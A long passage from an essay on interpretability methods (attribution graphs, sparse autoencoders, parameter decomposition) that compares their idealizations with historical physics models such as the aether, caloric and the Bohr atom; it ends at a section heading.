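Error nodes represent only the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, and leaving out how they are computed does not lower either score.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active just after the letter B in the list of options. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the model used that knowledge to determine which option its attention heads drew on. Even a graph with a replacement score of 1 could omit this step.

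The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and these stay inactive when it recognizes the person in a question. To find features like these, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about known and unknown people.

### Agreement on one prompt

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model is identical to the original only on the prompt it was built for, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

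The comparison somewhat overstates how well a transcoder with a constant error term approximates the original function. Both it and a first-order Taylor approximation match the function's value at that point, but the Taylor approximation also matches its slope. Suppose that part of a network computes x² and the transcoder computes 2x. At x = 3, the true value is 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3. If x rises to 3.1, the true value becomes 9.61 and the Taylor approximation gives 9.6, but the transcoder plus its error term gives only 9.2.

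Ameisen and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by making the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers.

Tests of individual connections are more encouraging. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real network. But these experiments also froze attention, which makes direct effects almost certain to agree with the graph, so only the indirect effects are a real test of it.

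Hanna and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B first identifies the state when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas. When they set these to negative four times their original strength and set features for California to ten times theirs, the most likely answer became "Sacramento". This supports the intermediate step, but the changes were far larger than normal variation, so the result provides little evidence about the weights in the graph.

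### Latents just below the cutoff

A small intervention can also change which latents are active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small language models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases.

Suppose that an SAE keeps only the two latents with the highest scores and sets the rest to 0, and that the three highest scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, so the SAE now keeps the third latent instead of the second. The second latent's activation drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph holds the original selection fixed, so it predicts that the second will drop only to 2.8 and the third will stay at 0. The error in this prediction is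 97% as large as the true change, which is only slightly better than predicting no change.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the highest ones again. For SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. ReLU SAEs have much less of this problem because their latents pass through zero smoothly. The standard graph's error for them was 0.075.

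Better predictions of the latents did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li put the predicted latents back into the network and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

In the example, if the two latents' directions are at right angles, the swap moves the reconstruction by about 4.2, even if the activation has barely moved. The residue, which error nodes represent, must then move almost as far the other way. In the real SAEs, the latents that entered or left the selection changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed. Li's test kept the residue at its old value, so the residue could not cancel the excess.

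Another of Li's tests supports the same conclusion. When a prediction across three consecutive layers went through the middle layer's SAE and left out the change in that SAE's residue, the error at the third layer was 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when the prediction used the whole activation.

The output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, and Li did not test the JumpReLU transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used. But the result gives a specific reason to distrust a constant error term when the set of active features changes.

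### Replacing attention as well

Some newer work replaces the attention heads too. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs of this kind for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and attention with a sparse substitute, with 30 features from each active on every square.

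In every layer, the average error of both substitutes was less than 30% as long as the average output they were approximating, and they explained more than 60% of the variance. The second figure is less reassuring, because explaining 60% of the variance leaves a typical error 63% as long as the typical deviation from the mean. Both figures can be true of the same module if much of its output is the same in every position.

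Lin and colleagues measured the connections between features by changing one feature in the real network and observing the others. Their experiments therefore include the residue, although their diagrams have no error nodes. In one position, White could checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%. Removing a white pawn not involved in the checkmate raised the probability to 92%. With the pawn still on the board, ablating a feature that detects the player's own pawn on that square raised it to 91%. The close match between these two interventions is better evidence for the feature's role than exact agreement on an unchanged position, though this is a single case that the researchers selected.

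### A correction and a fitted constant

Physicists also add terms to make an idealized model agree with measurements, but a good correction predicts new cases. In the earlier example of a block on a 30-degree slope, friction reduces the acceleration from 4.905 to 4.480 m/s². Someone who knew nothing about friction could subtract the difference of 0.425 and get the right answer. But on a 60-degree slope, subtracting the same constant gives 8.07 instead of the correct 8.25. At 2 degrees it gives −0.08, which would mean that the block accelerates uphill.

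The friction term, μg cos θ, changes with the slope, so the value of μ found at 30 degrees can also be used to predict the acceleration at 60 degrees. A wrong prediction would count against the theory.

An error node is more like a fitted constant, except that researchers recalculate it for every prompt, layer and token. In a network with 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a ten-token prompt requires 360 error nodes containing about 1.5 million numbers. With that many adjustable values, even random features would match the network exactly, so the match is not evidence for the transcoder's features.

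To turn an error node into a correction, researchers would need a rule that predicts the residue on new inputs. The linear formulas that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAE residues are a start. If similar formulas worked for transcoders, researchers could also give error nodes some inputs by tracing the predicted part of the residue back to earlier nodes, whose contributions sum to the activation. The rule would also have to predict how the residue changes when a feature is ablated, which Li's experiments provide a way to test.

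## Whether the dictionary idealizes the data or the computation

A dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give a misleading picture of the network. Researchers fit SAEs to activations, which depend on both the input text and how the network has processed it so far. If activations are sparse sums, the sparsity may come from the text, since any one sentence mentions few of the world's topics, or from the way the network computes.

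Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes two questions about idealization in machine learning. The model-world question is how a trained network idealizes something outside itself, such as the indicators of a disease. The model-model question is how an explanation method idealizes the network. Interpretability researchers intend SAEs as idealizations of this second kind. But activations carry so much information about the input that an SAE may model the text instead, in which case its latents would describe English accurately without providing information about the network.

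### Two networks with the same dictionary

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x and outputs its absolute value. One neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the next layer adds the two. For x = 2 the activation is (2, 0), for x = −2 it is (0, 2), and the output is 2 both times.

A TopK SAE with one active latent would find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and reconstruct every activation exactly. A researcher would label the latents "positive" and "negative", and the labels would predict perfectly when each latent is active. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates, so the sign doesn't affect the output.

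Ablation would not reveal this, because setting the active latent to zero changes the output from 2 to 0, so the latent passes the usual causal test. The researcher can detect it by moving the strength of 2 from the first latent to the second, which leaves the output at 2.

Now suppose that the next layer subtracts the second neuron from the first. The output is then x, so it depends on the sign of x. The activations are the same as before, so the dictionary is too. No method that uses only this layer's activations can distinguish the two networks.

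### The argument against activation-only methods

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, makes the general case. It contrasts features of the activations, which give a short description of the activations, with features of the model, which make the network's causal graph as simple as possible. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

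1. Activations are transformations of the inputs, so they inherit structure from the data that the network never uses.
2. Some of the structure that the network does use is not apparent in the activations of any single layer.
3. A method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation aims only at a compact description of them.
4. Such a method will therefore probably find features of the activations, which need not be features of the model.

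The first premise is hard to deny, because text reflects more regularities of the world than a finite network can learn to use. For example, if the values of two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, the activations may trace that curve even if the network treats the inputs as unrelated.

The post describes ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space, but the activations alone don't distinguish that direction from others. A larger layer might compute 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, and their ten-dimensional spaces would overlap. An SAE's latents could then look related to recognizable subtasks without matching the directions that the next layer reads.

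The third premise applies to the earlier example of coloured shapes, where the sparsest dictionary had a latent for "blue square" whether or not later layers used colour and shape separately. Tuning the penalty doesn't solve this, because the network might use either set of features for reasons unrelated to sparsity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) adds that latents may connect densely to those of the next layer even if few are active at once, since SAE training doesn't encourage sparse connections.

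One reply in the discussion under the post was that researchers can find latents first and then use interventions to determine which ones the network uses. The post's defenders answered that this concedes the point. They argued that a network's neurons also describe its activations, with no error, and that every feature is some combination of neurons, so the whole task is to work out the right combinations from later computation.

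Another reply was that it is useful to learn that a network represents red squares, even if it handles "red" and "square" separately. This is fair if the aim is to find out which concepts a network represents. It is less helpful for predicting the effect of removing "red", because the two dictionaries of coloured shapes gave different predictions for that kind of intervention.

A third reply was that the network itself constructs each layer's activations, and that these contain everything required for its prediction. Training shapes earlier layers to suit later ones, so activations carry indirect evidence about what later layers use. But training puts no particular pressure on the network to remove information that is useless but harmless, such as the sign in the two-neuron network.

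It is impossible to tell from one layer's activations what later layers do with them, but whether SAEs mostly find unused structure in practice is an empirical question. The post's defenders accept that they have no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be".

### Dictionaries of random networks

If a dictionary's sparsity came entirely from learned computation, an SAE should find little in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained TopK SAEs on each trained model and on three randomized versions of it. The first was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same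 mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model label each one, then use the label to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and the SAEs reconstructed both versions' activations about equally well. The scores differed more in the smallest model. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer network from a random one.

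As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network fresh random noise in place of every token's vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. This confirms that the scoring method doesn't give every latent a high score. The control can't measure how much the trained weights contribute, because activations computed from noise contain no information about the text, so no label about the text could predict them.

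Simple algebra accounts for part of the result. If an input is a sparse sum, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

A random linear map changes the features' directions but keeps their strengths, including the zeros, so a random layer can pass on sparsity that was already in its input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

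The latents did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In randomized networks, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a particular word.

A good label is therefore poor evidence of learned computation, but as Heap and colleagues state, this does not mean that SAEs miss such computation in trained networks. Their paper was first titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the later title makes a narrower claim, about the metrics.

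Other work supports the narrower claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the result as a reason not to infer a latent's meaning from its label score. Other measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones where label scores fail. In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, recurrence across seeds did this for GPT-2.

### Information that is present and information that is used

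A random network's activations contain much information about the text, but none of it helps the network predict anything. Trained networks also contain information they do not use, though to a lesser extent. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that someone can decode from an activation and information that the network's later steps use. As an example of information that is present but unused, they cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

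Chat models, for example, use information about refusal in their activations. Researchers have made these models refuse requests by adding a particular direction to the activations, so later layers evidently respond to that direction. A classifier that predicts refusals from activations would show only that the information is present.

Joshi and colleagues use the same example to show the limits of what an intervention can establish. The intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that refusal has no other mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around it.

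### Training on what happens next

One way to favour information the network uses is to change what the SAE has to reproduce. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's output into the network, ran the remaining layers and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the originals. Their end-to-end SAEs minimize the difference between the two sets of probabilities plus the usual sparsity penalty, with no requirement to reconstruct the activation.

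In the two-neuron network that adds, such an SAE would need only one latent, along (1, 1)/√2. It would reconstruct the activation (2, 0) as (1, 1), which gives the correct output of 2. The squared error would be half the activation's squared length, and the error would lie entirely along the direction that encodes the sign.

For one layer of GPT-2, Braun, Taylor and colleagues compared three SAEs that increased the network's prediction loss by similar amounts:

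| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and all later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

So more than half of the ordinary SAE's active latents represent things that hardly affect the prediction. Shi and colleagues' comparison of an ordinary SAE with an output-trained one also suggests this.

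The end-to-end SAE idealizes the network's behaviour from that layer onwards and leaves out anything that doesn't alter the output on the training text. This creates a new risk that its reconstructions may lead to the right output by an unusual route. With the purely output-trained SAE, the activations in later layers were much further from the original ones, which suggests that the network was reaching similar predictions by a different path. Adding the later activations to the training target largely fixed this. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training, and the purely output-trained latents were not robust across seeds.

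Jacobian SAEs instead target the connections between latents. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With 32 active latents on each side, 1,024 of its entries can differ from zero. Training minimizes both SAEs' reconstruction errors plus a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values, so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

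This method idealizes the wiring of one MLP. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, it produced much sparser connections than ordinary SAEs did, with only slightly worse reconstruction. That alone would be weak evidence about the network, since the method penalizes dense connections. Better evidence is that the method produced much sparser connections in trained networks than in randomized ones. Farnik and colleagues call this finding preliminary, but it suggests that training the network produces some of the sparsity.

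The method can still attribute structure in the data to the computation. One comment on the Apollo post describes an MLP that only rotates its inputs, which all lie on a curve. Two SAEs could divide the curve into the same pieces before and after the rotation, with each piece linked to its counterpart. The connections would be as sparse as possible, even though the MLP's computation doesn't depend on the curve.

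### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights, which determine what it computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a version that splits the weights into simple components that sum to the original, with as few components as possible needed for any one input. The method worked on toy networks where the correct decomposition was known, including one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, but it needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on real language models.

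Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ takes the dot product of the incoming activation with vᵢ and multiplies uᵢ by the result. Adding the remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

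A second network estimates which pieces each token needs. The remaining pieces must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. For example, if a weight of 3 is split into 3, 4 and −4, removing the last two together changes nothing, but removing only the 4 leaves −1. If researchers tested only joint removal, the decomposition could be full of invented pieces that cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search during training for the most harmful combination of removals.

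Their decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 are needed per token. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across runs with half to four times as many available pieces as the main run, whereas transcoders kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is an advantage over SAEs, whose units depend on dictionary size. The method would also distinguish the network that adds from the one that subtracts in the two-neuron example, because their weights differ. It might still assign positive and negative numbers to separate pieces, since each neuron matters for only half the inputs.

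Here the sum is exact, and the idealization is the claim that each token needs only a few of the pieces. Using all the pieces without Δ raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Using only the pieces that each token supposedly needs raises it to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces also changes the output. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness to such removals, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a determined search can exploit faint interference that no realistic experiment would trigger.

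They also accept that a short list of weights doesn't give a short description of the computation, since the pieces still interact through the network's nonlinear steps. The method also still depends on the data, because which pieces a token needs varies with the text researchers run through the network.

### When one dictionary describes both

The distinction between data and computation may be too sharp for a network that performs well. One reply to the Apollo post uses the good regulator theorem, a result from control theory, to infer that such a network must contain some weak copy of its training data in its weights. A language model improves its predictions by using regularities in text. For example, if a passage is in French, the next word probably is too. A latent for French can therefore describe the text and also mark something that later layers use, in which case it would idealize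 both the data and the computation.

The same reply gives a reason for describing both the data and the computation. Someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B couldn't judge whether it was safe without also knowing what A and B were, and they couldn't learn that from the weights alone.

However, the network's copy of the data's structure is weak, because the network needs to keep only what helps with its task. It may also reach the right answer by a different process from the one that produced the data, so Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the world that needs independent evidence. In the line-breaking study, for example, the network represents the character count, which is a fact about the text, with a curve that exists only in the network.

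The middle position is therefore most plausible for regularities that help to predict the next token. It does not justify assuming that a whole dictionary describes both the data and the computation, because a latent for a regularity the model does not use can have just as good a label.

### Telling the cases apart

To tell whether a dictionary idealizes the data or the computation, researchers have to vary the two independently, for example by keeping the text and randomizing the network's weights. A latent that reappears in the random network probably comes from the text. One that appears only after training reflects something the network learned, though later layers may not use it.

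Results are harder to interpret when the network stays the same and the text changes. A feature of the model should not depend on which text the researcher chose, but an SAE can find it only if that text activates it often enough. For example, SAEs trained on general text missed the refusal latent.

Inputs that break a pattern in the data give a more direct test. Suppose that y always equals x² in the training data. One network computes x + y, and another has learned the pattern and computes x + x² without using y. For x = 2 and y = 4, both output 6. For x = 2 and y = 1, the first outputs 3 and the second still outputs 6. Only the second network uses the pattern, but a dictionary fitted to ordinary data might describe it in both.

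The equivalent test for latents inside a language model is to replace one latent with another that the dictionary treats as different, such as "positive" with "negative", while keeping the overall strength the same. If the output changes in the way the labels imply, the network uses the distinction. If nothing changes over a wide range of inputs and outputs, the distinction probably reflects the data rather than the network's computation. Ablation can't replace this test because it removes what the two latents share as well as what distinguishes them.

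## Idealizations that physics kept and ones it dropped

Experiments like these can show whether a network uses one particular distinction, but not whether sparse features as a whole are the kind of false description that a science keeps. Physicists have used false descriptions for centuries, so their record gives some idea of which ones last. They still calculate with ideal gases and a perfectly uniform universe, but have abandoned the heat fluid called caloric, the light-carrying aether and Einstein's unchanging universe.

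Most physicists who used caloric and the aether believed they were real, so these abandoned descriptions were not idealizations in Weisberg's sense. That makes them more relevant here, because some interpretability researchers also hope that networks are literally made of features.

### Gases and critical points

Physicists kept the ideal gas law because they learned where it fails. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its molecules, supplies corrections for the molecules' size and attraction. These corrections are negligible at low density. The van der Waals equation includes both and, unlike the ideal gas law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

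The constants in that equation can also be compared with other measurements. The constant b is four times the volume of the molecules in a mole. For carbon dioxide it is 0.043 litres per mole, which implies a molecular diameter of about 0.32 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Experiments with crystals whose pores admit only small molecules give about 0.33 nanometres.

Physicists may also keep a model for a purpose it was not built for. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising devised the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and affect only their neighbours. According to Luo and Chua, physicists at first thought it irrelevant to real magnets, and experiments in the 1960s confirmed that it described them badly. By then, others had reinterpreted the grid as a fluid whose cells are full or empty, and were using it to study the critical point,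 where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Near that point, the change in pressure is proportional to the change in density raised to a power, δ. Older theories predicted a δ of 3, a 1964 calculation with the Ising model gave 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer than its rivals, but the match improved as physicists refined both the model and the experiments.

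### Two models of the universe

In 1917 Albert Einstein published the first model of the whole universe based on general relativity, his theory of gravity. *Spacetime Models for Cosmology* (Weatherall, 2025) describes the model's three assumptions: space is finite, matter fills it evenly, and nothing changes over time. Observations did not require any of these assumptions. Einstein wanted matter alone to determine the geometry of space, and a finite space freed him from assuming anything about conditions infinitely far away.

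General relativity had no such solution, so Einstein added a term to it, the cosmological constant Λ, which acts as a repulsion. If a is the distance between two distant pieces of matter, then

(acceleration of a) ÷ a = (Λc² − 4πGρ)/3

where ρ is the density of matter, G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. In a static universe, the repulsion and the attraction must cancel exactly. If the universe becomes 1% larger, its density falls by about 3%. The attraction weakens by 3% while the repulsion stays the same, so the universe keeps expanding. If it becomes slightly smaller, it collapses. A little friction changes a sliding block's acceleration only a little, but any small departure from Einstein's balance grows. Astronomers also found in the 1920s that distant galaxies are moving away from us.

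Cosmologists gave up the assumption that the universe doesn't change but kept the assumption that matter is spread evenly, although it is clumped into stars and galaxies. The philosopher Roberto Torretti complained in 2000 that they held the second assumption on principle and made no real attempt to correct it. Weatherall replies that they do correct it. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, has nearly the same temperature in every direction, with variations of about one part in 100,000. Cosmologists therefore treat the early universe as uniform with small ripples, and ignore effects that depend on the square of the ripples' size because those are about one part in ten billion.

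This first correction was enough to rule out dark matter made of fast-moving particles. It also implied how the pattern of hot and cold spots depends on the amounts of ordinary and dark matter and on the cosmological constant, so cosmologists could measure these quantities with data that the WMAP satellite team released in 2003. In 1998, two groups studying exploding stars had already found that the expansion is speeding up, which implies a small positive cosmological constant, and the satellite data supported this. The term that Einstein had added to get the answer he wanted had returned as a measured quantity. However, estimates of the current expansion rate from nearby exploding stars have been about 8% higher than those from the microwave background.

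Weatherall accepts that Torretti's worry would be justified if cosmologists practised what he calls Platonic idealization, which means starting from principles and treating any mismatch between them and the world as a failing of the world. Interpretability researchers would be doing this if they defined a feature as whatever an SAE finds, because no experiment could then show that a dictionary had the wrong features.

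### Caloric and the aether

Around 1800 many scientists thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, whose total amount never changed. The theory had real successes. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound as √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C this gives 280 metres per second, but the true speed is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the caloric it squeezes out to escape, so the air warms up and resists compression more strongly. His formula was

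speed = √(γP/ρ)

where γ is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air it is about 1.4, which gives 331 metres per second. Physicists still use the formula, because it requires only that heat stays in the compressed air, whatever heat is.

Physicists dropped caloric theory's claim that heat is conserved. In the 1840s James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat. Engines turn heat into work. An ideal engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin converts 40 of every 100 joules of heat into work and releases the other 60, whereas it would release all 100 if heat were conserved. Early steam engines converted only a few per cent, so the loss was easy to miss. When someone mixes hot and cold water, no heat turns into work, so treating heat as conserved still gives the right final temperature.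 Caloric theory was therefore valid under some conditions, but physicists could state those conditions only once they had the theory that replaced it.

The aether was supposed to be the medium in which light waves travel. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration of an elastic aether and derived how much of it a surface reflects. For light that strikes glass head-on, the reflected share is

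((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

where n, the refractive index, is about 1.5 for glass. This gives the correct value of 4%. But the aether needed properties that seemed incompatible. Light vibrates sideways, and only a solid can carry sideways vibrations through its interior, yet the planets moved through the aether without slowing down.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether by comparing light beams travelling at right angles. They expected a shift of 0.4 of an interference fringe and found less than a twentieth of that. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink along their direction of motion, by about five parts in a billion at the Earth's speed, which would cancel the expected shift even if the aether existed. In 1905 Einstein derived the same contraction without assuming an aether. James Clerk Maxwell's equations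 for electricity and magnetism also give Fresnel's 4% without an elastic medium, so physicists no longer needed one.

### The Bohr atom

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen is harder to classify. In it, the electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits and emits light when it jumps from one to another. Its energy in orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. Bohr's predictions agreed with the measured spectrum to three significant figures.

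Closer measurement showed that single lines in the spectrum were really groups of lines, known as fine structure. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld explained them by allowing elliptical orbits and including the increase in the electron's mass with speed that relativity predicts. His formula for the energy was

E = mc² ÷ √(1 + α²/(nᵣ + √(k² − α²))²)

where m is the electron's mass, α is about 1/137, and nᵣ and k are whole numbers that describe the orbit and add up to Bohr's n. The formula includes the energy of the electron's mass. For n = 2, the two possible orbits differ by 0.000045 electronvolts, about one part in 75,000 of Bohr's energy for that level.

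This was a textbook example of a Galilean correction. Sommerfeld derived it from relativity instead of fitting it, and it reduces to Bohr's result when the electron moves slowly compared with light. Exactly the same formula follows from the relativistic quantum mechanics that Paul Dirac introduced in 1928. Dirac's theory drops the electron's orbit and includes its spin, a kind of built-in rotation that Sommerfeld's theory lacked.

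Physicists had abandoned the orbits by then, and *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (Vickers, 2018) describes several of the problems. The formula gave the possible energies but not which jumps between them occur. Between 1916 and 1926 physicists considered six versions of the theory with different rules for the jumps, and none fitted all the measurements. The theory also had trouble with ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and with the effects of magnetic fields. Yet most physicists remained satisfied with the theory of hydrogen almost until they abandoned it. A well-founded correction supports only the assumption it repairs. Relativity had corrected how the electron moves along its orbit, but it could not correct the assumption that there is an orbit.

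Many physicists consider Sommerfeld's success a coincidence in which two errors, ignoring waves and ignoring spin, cancelled out. Vickers argues that no such cancellation occurred in the simpler theory without relativity. A more accurate treatment adds ½ to each of the two whole numbers whose sum determines the energy. The lowest energy level then comes from ½ + ½ = 1 instead of 0 + 1 = 1, and the list of energies doesn't change, so leaving out the halves was harmless without a second error to cancel it.

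The relativistic case is more difficult, because no one can remove spin from Dirac's theory to see what difference it makes. The physicist Stefan Keppeler calculated that the missing halves and the missing spin do cancel there. Vickers maintains that the old and new theories share enough relevant structure to explain the success. His argument about the simpler theory is convincing, but it doesn't by itself refute Keppeler's calculation.

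### Whether false orbits can explain

The philosopher Alisa Bokulich argues that Bohr's model explains the hydrogen spectrum even though its electron orbits don't exist. In *Models and Explanation* (2017), she sets three conditions for this kind of explanation. The explanation must make essential use of the model, the model must correctly capture how the phenomenon would change if things had been different, and a justification must specify where, and how far, to trust the model.

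Light rays are an everyday example of an idealization that physics kept. According to the wave theory there are no rays, but they are still the natural way to explain a sharp shadow. Rays work when openings are much wider than the wavelength, which for visible light is about half a thousandth of a millimetre. Many sounds have wavelengths of around a metre, similar to the width of a doorway, so they spread out as they pass through it and we can hear someone we can't see.

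Nguyen (2020), in *Do fictions explain?*, objects that this treats two questions as one. Newton's theory correctly describes how the tides depend on the positions of the Sun and Moon, so it can explain why today's tide is unusually high. But it explains why the tides depend on those positions by a gravitational force, and general relativity has no such force. Either the theory can't explain the dependence, or we reinterpret "force" as standing for something real, in which case it is no longer a fiction. Other critics argue that the orbits contribute only convenient mathematics. Bokulich replies that the physical picture also gives insight that the mathematics alone doesn't.

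Nguyen's distinction applies to SAE latents. Suppose that strengthening a "coffee" latent reliably makes a network write about coffee. The latent can then help explain why coffee appears in the text, but not why changing the activation in that direction has this effect, which depends on the later weights. Saying that the network represents coffee there would explain the effect only if the latent matched something that later layers use as a unit. Latents do have one advantage over Bohr's orbits, which physicists can't alter because the orbits don't exist. Researchers can add a latent's direction to an activation and observe what happens.

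### What separates the cases

| Case | Regime of validity | Corrections | Independent measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas | Low density | From statistical mechanics | Agree |
| Uniform universe | Very large scales | From general relativity, by adding small ripples | Mostly agree |
| Bohr atom | Atoms with one electron and no magnetic field | From relativity, but only for the electron's motion | Agree on hydrogen's energies; other atoms conflict |
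| Caloric | Processes without work, recognized only later | From the theory that replaced it | Joule's results conflict |
| Aether | None that physicists could state | Contraction added to fit an experiment | Searches for motion through it failed |
| Static universe | None that lasts, since small departures grow | Constant added to keep it static | Motions of galaxies conflict |

The successful models have a known regime in which they hold, corrections from a deeper theory, and support from different kinds of measurement. None of these is enough alone. For example, physicists replaced the Bohr atom even though it had an excellent correction.

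We can also remove an idealized entity from a model and see which results remain. This test sorts the parts of a model better than it sorts whole models. The speed of sound doesn't depend on caloric, the 4% reflection doesn't depend on the aether, and the fine-structure formula doesn't depend on orbits. Physicists could therefore keep these results after dropping the entities, and the results had never been strong evidence for the entities. The gas law at low density doesn't depend on molecules being points either, but physicists had never believed that molecules were points, so they lost nothing by giving up that assumption.

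### The part that did the work

Scientific realists, who regard a theory's success as evidence that it is at least partly true, usually say that what survived was the part responsible for the success. *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi, 2015) shows how a false model can contain such a part without anyone having stated it. Suppose a model describes four people who each know the other three, when there are really six people who each know three others. The model will still correctly predict any behaviour that depends only on each person knowing three others.

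Saatsi does not think every successful model contains a truth of this kind. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' positions well, but no refinement of it would describe how the planets really move.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan argued against scientific realism by listing successful theories, such as those of caloric and the aether, whose central terms referred to nothing. He concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that its entities exist. By the same reasoning, a label's success in predicting a latent's activity is poor evidence that the feature it names exists in the network.

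John Worrall answered in 1989 with structural realism, the view that science gets the structure of the world right even when it is wrong about what has that structure. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates in a light wave, but his equations for reflection carried over into Maxwell's theory. Stemeroff (2022) objects that mathematical structure describes something physical only within a wider theoretical framework, and that framework may not survive. For instance, a quantity in Fresnel's equations that once stood for the motion of the aether now stands for the strength of an electric field.

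It is also much easier to identify which part of a theory was responsible for its success after a later theory has replaced it. In 1916 the orbits seemed to be responsible for the success of Sommerfeld's theory. Interpretability researchers don't have a later theory, so they can only guess what will survive. The most likely candidates are the subspaces that recur across dictionaries and the measured effects of interventions, rather than individual latents.

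### Sparse features by the same criteria

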